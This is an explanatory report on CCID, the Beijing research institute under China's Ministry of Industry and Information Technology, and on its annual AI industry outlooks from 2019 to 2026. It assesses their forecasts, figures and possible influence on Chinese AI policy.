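# CCID's reports on China's AI industry

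## What is CCID, and what does it publish about AI?

The China Center for Information Industry Development, known as CCID, is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the ministry responsible for manufacturing, telecommunications, electronics and software. CCID advises the ministry and local governments, tests software, runs conferences and publishes newspapers and journals. Its researchers cover subjects including trade policy, commercial spaceflight and AI. Every winter they issue an outlook for the Chinese AI industry in the year ahead, and Chinese news media repeat its figures for the size of the industry and the number of AI firms. In Chinese, the institute is called 赛迪研究院, where 赛迪 (*saidi*) imitates the sound of "CCID".

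### The institute and its ministry

CCID is a public institution (事业单位), which means that the state set it up and controls it, as it does public hospitals and universities, but that it is neither a government department nor a company. In 赛迪研究院's *中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025), a notice advertising postdoctoral posts, CCID says that it is directly under MIIT and began in 2000. It had more than 2,600 staff in 2025. Its policy research arm, CCID Think Tank (赛迪智库), consists of 19 research institutes. CCID also includes the China Software Testing Center and 20 companies that it controls. Since 2000 it has worked for more than 20 central government departments, more than 400 local governments and more than 5,000 firms and other industry bodies. In July 2026 it added a research centre that will advise Jiangsu province on manufacturing, according to Jiangsu Provincial Government's *CCID (Jiangsu)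 Advanced Manufacturing Research Center Launched* (2026).

The ministry's leaders influence what the think tank studies. 赛迪研究院's *赛迪 2024年第1期* (2024), an issue of the in-house magazine, summarises a speech that Xin Guobin, then a vice-minister, gave to CCID's annual think-tank meeting in January 2024. Xin asked the researchers to focus on the government's central tasks, catch problems early, and tell the "China story" of industrialisation well. A forecaster can try to both catch problems and tell that story well, but the two aims conflict when the news is bad. CCID's president, Zhang Li, told the same meeting that the institute would work in 2024 under the leadership of the ministry's Communist Party group. An outlook from CCID Think Tank is therefore a view from inside the government system, and its writers probably have little room to call a government policy a failure.

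A research office in the think tank's institute for informatisation and software handles AI. The office's deputy director, Liu Lichao, presented the outlook for 2026 to the press, according to *报告预计明年我国人工智能产业维持高速增长态势* (周, 2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. CCID also tests AI models itself. In an earlier issue of the magazine (赛迪研究院, 2023), it reported that its AI laboratory was evaluating "large models", the usual Chinese term for large general-purpose AI models.

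### The consulting company

CCID Consulting (赛迪顾问) is a commercial market research and consulting firm whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2002. According to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the firm's ownership chain runs through a holding company, CCID Group Co, to CCID and then to MIIT, the ultimate controlling party. The firm's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts CCID's stake at 70.14%.

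CCID Consulting's customers are government bodies, industrial parks and firms, which paid it 287 million yuan in 2025. About 60% of that was for consulting, which includes regional strategies, industrial plans and feasibility studies. Another third came from running innovation centres for governments and parks and from organising conferences, and the remaining 7% came from data services. The largest client supplied only 3% of sales. In the first half of 2026 revenue fell by 39%, and consulting revenue by 54%. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) attributes the decline to competition, changes in demand and tighter budgets.

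These accounts list no separate revenue for published research. In the annual report, the company's chair, Shen Wen, treats it as a way to raise the firm's professional influence. The free reports seem to serve partly as advertising for the paid work. This is common among consultancies, but many of the firm's customers are local governments that want to attract the industries the reports describe.

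The company and the institute also trade with each other. Under agreements for 2025 to 2027, the institute and its affiliates may buy up to 14.25 million yuan of consulting, data and innovation-centre services a year from the company, equal to about 5% of the company's 2025 revenue. The company may buy up to 9.15 million yuan of the same kinds of service from them. Actual dealings have been far smaller. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about 0.3 million yuan from its sister bodies and paid them 1.5 million, mostly for premises and property management.

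Managers also move between CCID and CCID Consulting. Yang Dongri headed CCID's institute for small and medium-sized firms until May 2023 and then became a deputy general manager at CCID Consulting. In December 2025 Yang went on secondment to the Jinan city government's industry bureau. CCID Consulting's customers include bureaus of this kind.

### The newspaper and the names

CCID's third outlet, after the think tank and the company, is *China Electronics News* (中国电子报), a trade newspaper. Its journalists work within CCID Media, which CCID manages alongside the consulting company, according to the institute's b2match profile, *China Center for Information Industry Development*. CCID's Party committee wrote in the 2024 magazine that it would use the institute's "five newspapers and eleven journals" to publicise official thinking on manufacturing. CCID's forecasts in *China Electronics News*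 are therefore published without an outside editor.

All these bodies have 赛迪 in their names, and press reports often don't distinguish between them. Xinhua credited the outlook for 2026 to the institute, while *China Electronics News* has credited earlier ones to CCID Think Tank. Both are right, because the think tank is part of the institute. The companies are harder to tell apart from the institute. Nature Index's *China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)*, an entry in a database of scientific publishing, gives the institute's Chinese name and adds "CCID Group" in brackets, a name people also use for the holding company. English names vary too. The consulting firm's filings have "Center of" where the institute writes "Center for", and ROR (2018), a registry of research organisations, uses a different name that begins "China Electronic".

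A number credited only to "赛迪" or "CCID" may come from policy researchers who serve the ministry or from market analysts who serve paying clients. The last two characters of the full Chinese name usually show which, with 智库 for the think tank and 顾问 for the consulting company.

### The kinds of publication

CCID Think Tank publishes an outlook on the AI industry (人工智能产业发展形势展望) every year. The 2026 edition came out in December 2025 with a companion outlook on "future industries" such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The think tank also publishes outlooks for many other industries at the same time of year.

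According to its annual report, CCID Consulting publishes its own field studies, yearly market reports, shorter "insights", in-depth studies, and series on information technology and advanced manufacturing. The report highlights one title for 2025, *2025 IT Trends* (2025 IT趋势), which covers the whole of information technology. Much of the company's research circulates as slide decks, with a chart and a few lines of text per page. A company profile on moomoo, a site for investors, also lists industry indices and "top 100" rankings. The rankings call for the most caution, because CCID Consulting sells advice to firms and industrial parks and so has a commercial interest in how they are ranked.

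White papers are longer reports on one technology or market, and the 2025 recruitment notice lists writing them among the duties of a testing post. CCID also edits blue books (蓝皮书), the common Chinese name for an institute's book-length survey of a field over the past year. The press also reports individual CCID market estimates, including one for generative AI in December 2023.

### How an outlook appears

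CCID Think Tank usually releases its outlooks in December, and most readers see the shortened versions that *China Electronics News* prints around the turn of the year. On 29 December 2023, the newspaper published the 2024 outlook for electronics manufacturing under the byline of a think-tank "situation analysis" group (中国电子报, 2023). In January 2019, it ran a special series, *赛迪展望2019*. In an editor's note, the newspaper said the think tank had recently released its reports for the year and that it was excerpting their main content for industry and decision-makers (中国电子报, 2019).

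Two outlooks from that January page show the usual structure, though neither is about AI. The one on the use of information technology across the economy opens with eight judgements on 2019, most of which pair a review of 2018 with a prediction. It then lists four problems in a single sentence: demand for new skills, the difficulty of taxing digital firms, outdated rules and the need for new forms of supervision. It ends with five recommendations, each with several sub-points. The outlook on the industrial economy has five judgements, one sentence listing five problems, and five recommendations. The problems may well get more space in the full reports, but the published versions cover at length what is going well and what the government should do, with very little on how serious the difficulties are.

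The researchers write before the year is over, so their figure for the current year is often a forecast. The 2019 outlook put Chinese spending on information products and services at 2.3 trillion yuan for the first half of 2018 and forecast exactly double that, 4.6 trillion, for the whole year. A newspaper that quotes the second figure the following spring can easily report the forecast as a result.

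CCID gets some of its data from other organizations. Its electronics outlook for 2024 uses phone and computer shipments from IDC, a market research firm, and chip sales from semiconductor trade associations. CCID noted there that most forecasters were optimistic about the world market, but it called the recovery shaky and predicted a steady pick-up in China. In its 2019 outlook on the industrial economy, CCID similarly predicted that conditions abroad would slow exports while investment at home rose. Most of the bad news in these two outlooks comes from outside China.

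### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set minimum sizes for the AI industry in three target years. These targets gave the industry a benchmark and form the background to the AI outlooks. The plan separates the core AI industry from the related industries that AI is supposed to help grow.

| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
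|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

These targets imply that the core industry would grow about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year after that. Related industries would grow about 38% a year until 2025 and then about 15% a year. The plan gives no statistical rule for which firms or sales belong in the core, so whoever does the counting has to decide.

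The money targets were part of a larger aim to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Richard Uber, a US Air Force officer who studied the plan and the bodies that carry it out, observed in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* that Chinese industries often meet the numerical goals in such plans, but he warned that these goals might be favouring quantity over quality in AI. Liu Lichao put the core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan by September 2025, over twice the target for that year, though the comparison depends on what is counted as part of the core industry.

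### CAICT, CESI and the view in English

Two of MIIT's other institutes also write about AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) dates from 1957, according to its profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin. It grew out of telecoms research and was long called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a Stanford University guide to Chinese technology policy, its technical departments advise industry on standards and trials. Like CCID, CAICT publishes AI industry figures. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), founded in 1963, develops standards and does testing and certification, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's profile, *China Electronics Standardization Institute*. CCID focuses more than either on industrial policy and consulting, although all three do some testing.

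Readers of English are much more likely to have come across CAICT or CESI than CCID. In November 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese technology documents, listed its seven most noteworthy translations of Chinese white papers on the AI industry, none of them by CCID (CSET, 2023). CAICT wrote three, one jointly with a research arm of the online retailer JD. CESI wrote another three, and Qianzhan, a private market research firm, wrote the last.

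That is weak evidence about quality, since the list reflects one centre's choices and includes only long reports translated in full. CCID's most regular work on AI is a short annual forecast that many people read in a newspaper, and it would hardly have qualified. Still, an English reader of these seven papers can learn what CAICT thought of Chinese AI software frameworks and which AI standards CESI was planning, but not that a third institute under the same ministry issues a forecast for the industry every year.

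## What did the reports say in the years after the 2017 plan?

MIIT followed the State Council's July 2017 plan with its own three-year plan for the AI industry. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry's document gave more immediate guidance up to 2020 and included some measurable goals. *China Electronics News* printed shortened versions of CCID Think Tank's AI outlooks for 2019 and 2020, which are still in its online archive. The editions for 2018, 2021 and 2022 are much harder to find.

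CCID's outlook for 2019 hardly mentioned weaknesses and described an industry that was coming together. A year later, after the US government had put several of China's best-known AI companies on a trade blacklist, CCID was far blunter about the industry's weaknesses.

### The outlook for 2019

CCID counted 2,000 AI firms in China at the start of 2018, according to the text in *China Electronics News* of 15 February 2019. It thought they were beginning to form a supply chain, with some providing hardware and data, others developing the core technology and others selling applications. It expected the links between these firms to become much stronger in 2019. Firms were clustering around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta, and CCID named Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangdong, Anhui and Zhejiang as places where a specialised AI industry was beginning to form.

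CCID put the core AI industry at 18 billion yuan in early 2018 and related industries at 220 billion. The 2017 plan called for a core industry of over 150 billion by 2020, so by CCID's figures the industry would have had to double every year for three years. The printed outlook doesn't mention the target or how far away it was.

CCID predicted that in 2019 China would be among the world's advanced countries in computer vision, speech and language processing, robots, automated driving and consumer drones. It was especially keen on "edge" AI, which runs on or near the user's device instead of in a distant data centre. Citing data from the research firm IHS, it put demand for edge AI at $400 million in 2017 and $1.9 billion in 2018, and expected growth of over 400% in 2019, which would have meant a market of more than $9.5 billion.

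CCID mostly named companies as examples of AI in use. Haier had moved from selling household appliances to running a platform that combined hardware, software and services, and Huawei had put an AI processor in its Honor Magic phones. CCID came closest to comparing China with the United States on self-driving cars. It said Google's Waymo had already started a commercial service in Phoenix, while Baidu had the most mature technology among Chinese firms.

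The printed text has no section on problems, although the newspaper's editors may have cut one, so readers have to infer the weaknesses from the recommendations. CCID wanted the government to fund research on AI chips, sensors and algorithms, and to help build a Chinese-designed deep learning platform. It also wanted Chinese open-source platforms to join the international mainstream, which implies they had not yet done so. Its other proposals included shared training data, test sites for self-driving cars, tax cuts for AI products, more specialist training, and laws and ethical rules to manage risks.

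Other CCID researchers wrote more frankly that winter in the electronics outlook in *China Electronics News* (2019), saying that weak core technology, components, materials and equipment were still holding Chinese manufacturers back and that the industry's profits had fallen sharply. The software outlook on the same page described AI as an industry in its early, accelerating stage and partly credited MIIT's three-year plan for progress in speech and image recognition.

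### What the newspaper added

On 28 December 2018, seven weeks before the 2019 outlook was printed, the reporter Li Jiashi cited parts of it in a *China Electronics News* article on the ministry's AI plans (2018). Li credited CCID with the number of firms and the findings on the supply chain, clusters and applications. But Li presented "over 2,000" AI firms as the current number, whereas the text printed in February gives 2,000 for the start of the year.

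Most of the other figures in the article are not in the printed outlook. Li wrote that the Chinese AI market would grow from $900 million in 2017 to $9 billion in 2022, citing only "relevant data". Li also wrote that investors had made 172 AI deals worth 8.7 billion yuan in Shenzhen in 2018. The figures for edge AI are the same as CCID's, but Li credited them to IHS, misspelt as "HIS", and did not mention CCID.

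The article's main criticism also seems to be Li's own. Li called the Chinese industry top-heavy because it valued applications and neglected the technology underneath. Li argued that even the basic algorithms needed more work, writing that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had found a fatal flaw in the method in 2017. This warning proved misleading, because deep learning is the method behind today's large models. The complaint about neglected foundations was sounder, and CCID made a similar one itself a year later.

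### The outlook for 2020

CCID's next outlook, which *China Electronics News* (2020) printed on 10 January 2020, begins with algorithms, data and computing power, the three things CCID said drive AI forward.

CCID's account of algorithms was already dated. It listed variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two methods for generating new examples that resemble the training data, among the algorithms emerging in 2019, but researchers had introduced them in 2013 and 2014. The printed text does not mention the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large models.

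In its discussion of data, CCID expected 50 billion devices to be connected to the internet of things in 2020. A year earlier, it had forecast 20.4 billion worldwide for the same year. It gave no source for either number and did not explain the change.

CCID said that China still relied mainly on GPUs for computing power, the graphics processors that most developers use to train AI. It predicted that in 2020 other kinds of chip would become the underlying hardware for Chinese AI, including ASICs, which are designed for one kind of task, and FPGAs, which users can reconfigure after buying them. This would not necessarily have made China more independent, since CCID also listed Xilinx, an American company known for its FPGAs, among the foreign suppliers on which Chinese firms depended.

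CCID reported that 19 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had published AI plans, and that 16 of those had set targets for the size of the industry. It expected more cities to apply in 2020 to become pilot zones for AI applications (人工智能创新应用先导区), where they would try out AI in fields such as health care, finance, transport and manufacturing. It singled out Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen for having effective policies.

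CCID predicted that investors would put more money into uses that were easy to bring to market, such as retail, driverless vehicles, medicine and education, and would keep funding start-ups with leading scientists and strong underlying technology. It noted that AI firms had raised 45 billion yuan in 2015 and over 47.8 billion in the first half of 2019. It left out the years in between, so its figures don't show whether investment was still rising in 2019 or had already peaked.

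### The warning about American pressure

In October 2019, the US Department of Commerce added Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu to its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies on it. CCID saw this as a turning point. It wrote that the United States had restricted components, advanced equipment and intellectual property licences in 2018 and 2019, but from 2020 would concentrate on companies that apply AI, and then extend the pressure to the whole supply chain. CCID thought this could hurt the companies' basic research and model training, and make it harder for them to sell abroad, list on American stock exchanges or restructure across borders.

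CCID wrote that the US government had acted because the companies' activities conflicted with American foreign policy interests. It left out the specific accusation that the companies were implicated in human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

The forecast was partly right. In August 2020 the Trump administration moved to ban the Chinese consumer apps TikTok and WeChat. But in October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so components became the main target again.

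### The gap with the United States

CCID was much more direct about China's weaknesses than it had been in the previous year's printed text. It said that investment in basic innovation was seriously inadequate and that the foundations in computing power and algorithms were relatively weak. Its main comparisons were these:

| Area | United States and other foreign leaders | China |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending by AI firms | US firms had 61% of the world total | Up 34%, but a clearly smaller share |
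| Patents | Owners still paid to maintain 85.6% of US patents after five years | Over 30,000, the most in the world, but inventions were only 23% of applications |
| Servers | IBM, HPE and Dell were the top three suppliers | Inspur, Lenovo, H3C and Huawei had limited shares |
| Chips | Qualcomm, Nvidia, AMD, Xilinx and others supplied Chinese firms | Cambricon and others were only starting out |
| Deep learning software | American organisations controlled TensorFlow and Caffe | Baidu, 4Paradigm and Megvii had not won wide acceptance |

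CCID did consider China one of the world leaders in the amount of data it had and in putting algorithms to use.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. CCID never gave China's share of research spending, so a reader can't tell how large the gap was. It said that 95% of Chinese AI design patents and 61% of utility models (a cheaper kind of patent with less strict requirements) would lapse after five years, but it compared these with American AI patents in general and didn't say how many Chinese invention patents survive. The list of chip suppliers was also out of date, since it included EMC, which Dell had bought in 2016, and Avago, which had changed its name to Broadcom the same year.

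Still, the overall judgement about chips and software usefully corrected what the newspaper itself had been printing. Eighteen days earlier, *China Electronics News* had reported that some Chinese AI technology was beginning to lead the world, that a chip from Tsinghua University was a thousand times more efficient than existing GPUs, and that the Chinese market for AI chips was booming. CCID's researchers looked instead at which chips and software Chinese firms were using, which is better evidence of how exposed the industry was to foreign restrictions.

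CCID also warned about the misuse of AI for deepfakes and "algorithmic warfare", meaning the use of AI in military intelligence, weapons and command. People with no special skills could now make convincing fake videos with free code. CCID saw risks to elections, diplomacy and society.

The recommendations only partly match these problems. CCID's headline advice was to build basic capacity, centred on computing power. The measures listed under it are libraries of algorithms, datasets, public service platforms, 5G networks, hardware for edge computing and better measurement of what companies gain from automation. None would directly help a Chinese company make a chip to replace Nvidia's. The full report may have gone further.

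CCID also wanted a detailed map of the AI supply chain, including small specialist firms, so that the government could prepare responses to American restrictions. It wanted officials to help companies sell outside the United States and to advise them on compliance and patent lawsuits. It called for a Chinese code of AI ethics, and for work with the United Nations, the European Union and the G20 on international rules for "responsible AI".

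### The series in 2021 and 2022

CCID kept publishing its outlooks, which continued to discuss dependence on foreign technology. In January 2021, *China Electronics News* carried that year's outlooks for electronics and software. The electronics researchers wrote that China could only move ahead through independent innovation and a more tightly connected supply chain. The software researchers predicted a much larger market for domestic replacements for foreign computer systems, and progress on basic and industrial software, where China was weak.

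The newspaper's own coverage of AI was more optimistic. In December 2021, the reporter Shen Cong wrote in *China Electronics News* that 2021 had been the first year of large-scale commercial AI, and that the quality of Chinese patents and technology had improved considerably. The article's chart of AI adoption by industry used IDC data, so it is not a substitute for CCID's outlook for 2022.

### Did CCID influence the open competitions?

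MIIT held its annual work conference on 27 December 2018 and announced that in 2019 it would use open competitions for key AI tasks. Under this method, called 揭榜挂帅, the government publishes a list of problems, organisations apply to solve them, and officials choose the strongest candidates and encourage local governments to support them. CCID had just released its 2019 outlook, and Li's article the next day discussed the two together. That alone does not show that the ministry was acting on its think tank's advice.

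The dates don't support that. Li reported that MIIT issued the work plan for the competitions in November, and the ministry must have started drafting it earlier. Li described CCID's outlook as recent at the end of December, so it probably came out after the plan.

The printed outlook does recommend competitions for demonstration projects, in which AI companies and their customers would develop a solution for a particular setting. But the ministry's scheme, as Li described it, was mainly meant to overcome bottlenecks in core technology. CCID may have been suggesting a new use for a method its ministry had already adopted, in which case the ministry influenced the think tank.

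CCID advises MIIT, and its researchers could still have helped design the scheme privately, months before they published anything. Publication dates can't show whether they did. Better evidence would be a dated CCID draft, an acknowledgement from the ministry, or an unusual proposal that appeared first in CCID's work and later in policy.

The later competitions are not much help either. The guide to the 2021 round, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2021), set targets for the kind of chip that CCID had said China lacked. By 2023, a chip for training AI in data centres was to perform 128 trillion operations a second in BF16, a number format common in AI training, while typically using no more than 400 watts. According to *China Electronics News*, the 2023 round had 52 topics across general-purpose AI, humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the metaverse.

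The chip tasks fit CCID's 2020 diagnosis, but many others were saying the same. In their 2021 study of China's core AI hardware and software, *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究*, Gao Lei, Fu Yongquan, Li Dongsheng and colleagues also called for more research money, stronger open-source platforms and demonstration projects. The ministry could have got the idea from any of them, or from its own staff.

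## What have the reports said since generative AI arrived?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year Chinese companies had built well over a hundred large models. These models became the main subject of CCID's AI outlooks. The same research group at CCID Think Tank wrote the outlooks for 2024 and 2026, which *China Electronics News* printed in January of those years. Other parts of CCID published articles, slides and short briefs on AI.

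### From 2024 to 2025

In its outlook for 2024, CCID counted 188 Chinese large models as of November 2023, 27 of them general-purpose, and thought this was too many. Developers had mostly trained on the same public collections of English text, so their models were similar. CCID believed that only large institutions and leading companies could afford the necessary data, and it warned that smaller companies following the trend would waste their money and inflate a bubble. DeepSeek, a small company though backed by a hedge fund, soon showed that this view was too simple, and two years later CCID named its models first among those driving the industry's growth.

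CCID suggested that developers register the training of any model above a certain size, in order to reduce the number of near-identical models. Western proposals for such thresholds usually aim to catch dangerous capabilities early.

The report also listed the cost of computing power as a concern, but explained it badly. It described models that have to process data in sequence, and said training time grows exponentially with model size. The transformer avoids that sequential processing, and the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to model size multiplied by the amount of training data.

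In June 2024, *China Electronics News* (2024) ran an article by CCID Think Tank's Future Industries Research Centre on AI in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The centre wanted China to have three to five globally competitive AI companies by 2030. It admitted that most Chinese uses of AI were still small pilots and that China was well behind developed countries in this respect. Two of the article's four groups of recommendations, on computing costs and on partnerships with industry, repeat the January outlook almost word for word. The same advice in two CCID texts is therefore weak evidence that two teams reached it independently.

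CCID's electronic information institute produced a set of slides on general AI in April 2025. The institute used "AGI" for systems that control traffic lights, plan lessons and send people government notices. "General-purpose AI" would be a better translation, because "AGI" in English usually means AI that can match people at nearly everything. The institute expected developers to concentrate on making models smarter instead of bigger, and thought reasoning would become the main area of competition. It also expected quantum computers to provide more computing power for AI, a far more speculative prediction.

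### What CCID expected of 2026

In its outlook for 2026, CCID predicted that China's AI industry would keep growing fast, thanks partly to DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and AI Plus, the government programme to spread AI through the economy.

CCID's second judgement was that Chinese models would get better at understanding the physical world. It had high hopes for "world models", which learn how a scene looks and changes and could help humanoid robots and self-driving cars make sensible decisions. It also expected models to get better at working out causes, which would make them more useful for developing drugs and materials. As evidence of progress in 2025, CCID noted that Tencent's Voyager had come top in a Stanford University test of world models, and that an audio-video model from Tsinghua University had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini in several tests. But GPT-4o was more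 than a year and a half old by then, so beating it was weak evidence about the current gap with American companies.

CCID predicted that companies would use Chinese-made chips at scale in some settings, and that seems to have happened. In October 2026 CCID reported that Chinese computing hardware and large models were being used in more than 1,000 applications across 20 industries, according to IT Home, a technology news site. But a prediction about "some settings" was easy to fulfil, and computing power is still scarce. The research firm IDC wrote in *2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2026), a study of computing power for AI in China, that makers of advanced chips and memory could not expand as fast as demand, and it expected the shortage to last for years.

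CCID's judgement on agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, has dated fastest. Its examples included a Zhipu agent that operates shopping and social media apps on a phone, a financial agent from Baidu, ByteDance's AI earphones and several companies' robots, but no agent for writing software. By September 2026, IDC found that coding agents were the first to reach large-scale use, because programming tasks have clear limits and developers can check the results. Office agents were also spreading quickly. CCID was right that companies would use agents much more, but it overlooked the main use. It had partly caught up by May, when its researchers wrote about the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor and the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

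CCID's last judgement was that AI would move from customer service into research and production, and that robots would be used on a large scale. The public has taken up generative AI quickly. CCID reported 515 million users in China in June 2025, and a year later the China Internet Network Information Center put the number at over 700 million.

The effect of AI on factories is harder to judge. CCID reported in October 2026 that China had built more than 500 top-grade smart factories, covering over 80% of the main branches of manufacturing. A month earlier, IDC found that agents in manufacturing, health care and energy were still at the pilot stage and far from practical use. Both findings can be true, because a factory can be highly automated without using agents. But they suggest that the number of smart factories is a poor measure of how far large models have changed production.

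### The four problems

The first problem CCID identified was that Chinese companies had trouble getting advanced chips for training AI and the related cloud services. This threatened to raise their costs, make supplies less reliable and slow new products. CCID also expected them to face more hidden barriers when looking for projects and partners abroad.

The second was that large models were doing worse than expected on complex tasks. Some medical and industrial work needs accuracy of at least 99.9%, and CCID said models could not meet this standard. They struggled with rare diseases and complicated product defects, lost track of tasks with many steps, and made up drug doses and laws. Earlier in the same outlook, CCID had written that Chinese reasoning models surpassed people with PhDs in physics, chemistry and biology. Both claims could be true, since answering exam questions is very different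 from doing a job in a hospital, but CCID did not explain how they fit together. The success of coding agents in 2026 has made its general verdict on complex tasks out of date, though IDC's findings suggest that the verdict still holds in much of traditional industry.

The third problem CCID identified was a shortage of good data, and it cited a forecast that high-quality data would run out in 2026. It said that Chinese made up only 1.3% of the text in a widely used training collection. In an article of January 2025, three of its researchers had put Chinese at no more than 5% of the training data for leading international models. Neither figure shows how much Chinese text Chinese companies hold. More usefully, the researchers also wrote that much of the available Chinese text contained errors, that developers labelled data inconsistently and that companies were reluctant to share it.

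The last problem was that models were expensive to train and run, while business customers were not used to paying for them and consumers were reluctant to. CCID wrote that most companies selling AI applications depended on one-off projects or government subsidies. This was a frank admission for an institute under MIIT, given how much Chinese industrial policy relies on subsidies.

By May 2026, CCID's smart economy research group was more optimistic. In its list of ten emerging sectors, it described a growing market in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, which providers often charge for. Chinese models were processing over 140 trillion tokens a day by March. The group also described companies that rent out agents by subscription. Others, such as Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, give models away to attract customers for their paid cloud services. The rest of the list ranges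 from new chip materials to AI companions and smart glasses. Some of the evidence was old. As its example of a specialised medical model, the group cited Google's Med-PaLM, with an exam score that Google announced in 2023.

On 31 October 2026, CCID released a report on ten trends in innovation. According to IT Home, CCID found that Chinese AI had for the first time used more data for inference (running finished models) than for training. Daily use had passed 175 trillion tokens by June, over 1,000 times the level at the start of 2024. CCID concluded that Chinese AI had moved from developing models to using them on an industrial scale.

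The figures show that people and companies are using AI far more, but not that the companies selling it have solved their money problem. Agents also use many tokens per task, which is one reason IDC gave for expecting token use to grow much faster than the number of agents. Token counts can therefore rise steeply without a similar rise in useful work.

### A Chinese CUDA and the ministry's plan

CCID grouped its recommendations for 2026 under core technology, data, funding and applications. The most specific was to build a "CUDA-like" software ecosystem. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. AI developers have used it for well over a decade, so moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting code or accepting slower performance.

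CCID wanted China to develop its own compilers, which turn a program into instructions for a chip, and operator libraries, which contain fast, ready-made versions of common calculations. It also wanted Chinese frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. It did not say whether Huawei and its Chinese rivals should share one set of tools. This omission is important because incompatible systems would split the developers each needs.

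The recommendations are less detailed on some of the problems CCID had just described. CCID called for better algorithms and data but set no targets for accuracy and proposed no tests of reliability. It made no recommendations about the barriers facing Chinese companies abroad.

MIIT and seven other government bodies published a plan for AI in manufacturing in January 2026, six days before the newspaper printed the outlook. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets targets for 2027, including 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and the spread of 500 typical applications. Its general measures overlap with much of CCID's advice:

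| Subject | CCID's advice | MIIT's opinions | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High-end chips and faster links between them | High-end training chips, chips for devices and faster links | Close |
| Software for chips | A Chinese counterpart to CUDA | Joint development of chips and software, with no mention of CUDA | Partial |
| Research | World models and brain-inspired AI | Laboratories for the same two fields | Close |
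| Datasets | Standard, shared datasets for major industries | 100 industrial datasets and guidelines for building them | Close |
| Rules for data | Clearer property rights and new ways to share data | Better data management inside companies | Weak |
| Funding | An AI investment fund and securities backed by patents and other intellectual property | A national AI investment fund | Partial |
| Applications | Model projects for others to copy | 500 typical applications and 1,000 model companies | Close |
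| Pricing | Subscriptions and payment by use | No direct counterpart | None |
| Foreign markets | No recommendation | Help with testing, compliance and sales abroad | None |

The ministry is very unlikely to have taken these ideas from the published outlook, because Xinhua reported the outlook's release on 22 December 2025 and the eight bodies finalised their document only three days later. Both texts followed the State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025, which probably explains much of the overlap. CCID may still have advised the ministry privately, as it may have done with the open competitions.

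The timing of an older proposal is slightly more consistent with CCID having had some influence on policy. In January 2024, CCID recommended vouchers to help companies pay for computing power, and two years later MIIT encouraged local governments to issue them.

### What changed after 2020

Large models and agents are the obvious additions since the 2020 outlook. Robots had already appeared in the outlook for 2019, but by 2026 CCID saw them as a way to use large models in the physical world. In 2020 it had written about how much investors were putting in, but by 2026 it was paying much more attention to whether AI companies could support themselves and where their revenue would come from.

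Chips and the software that developers use with them are still weaknesses. In 2020 CCID worried about the American frameworks TensorFlow and Caffe. By 2026 its main concern was CUDA, which lies underneath the frameworks and ties them to Nvidia's hardware. CCID also became less confident about data. It described the quantity of Chinese data as a strength in both years, but in 2026 it added that much of the data was of poor quality or withheld by its owners.

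CCID's tone changed most about American restrictions. In 2020 it named the United States, but in the outlook for 2026 it wrote only that Chinese companies "face limits" in getting chips and cloud services, without saying who imposed them. The outlook did not name the American government, though it named Nvidia's software and two American models.

CCID had no general rule against naming the United States. In its digital economy outlook for 2025, printed a year earlier, it accused the United States and the European Union of writing trade rules that served Western values and interests. The Chinese and American governments agreed to a trade truce in late 2025, which may have encouraged milder language. Chinese readers also knew the restrictions so well by then that they hardly needed an explanation.

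CCID remained just as keen on self-reliance despite the milder wording. In an October 2025 brief on a McKinsey report about technology trends, it noted that competition was becoming more regional and more concerned with national sovereignty, and recommended that China strengthen its control over its own technology.

### How CCID treats safety

CCID mostly treats safety as a matter of reliable products, ethics and technical standards. The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, so translations can make these passages sound more specific than they are.

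The 2024 texts have the most on AI's risks. In the January outlook, CCID recommended standards for testing whether large models were safe and reliable, better tools for detecting AI-generated text, and limits on where companies could use each type of model. In the June article, its Future Industries Research Centre said that making sure AI's "self-evolution" was beneficial and harmless was a major problem. This is the closest CCID comes in these texts to worrying that an AI system could develop in ways its makers don't want. The centre proposed "forbidden zones" for research that endangers society or public safety, and small supervised trials for the most advanced technologies. It gave no examples of research to forbid and did not explain how to test a system that was improving itself.

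By April 2025, CCID's electronic information institute was listing more familiar concerns: privacy, copyright, bias, unexplainable models and who is responsible when AI causes harm. In a brief on AI companions that September, CCID named privacy, standards and market development as the main challenges. It did not include emotional dependence among them, although people use these products for comfort and company.

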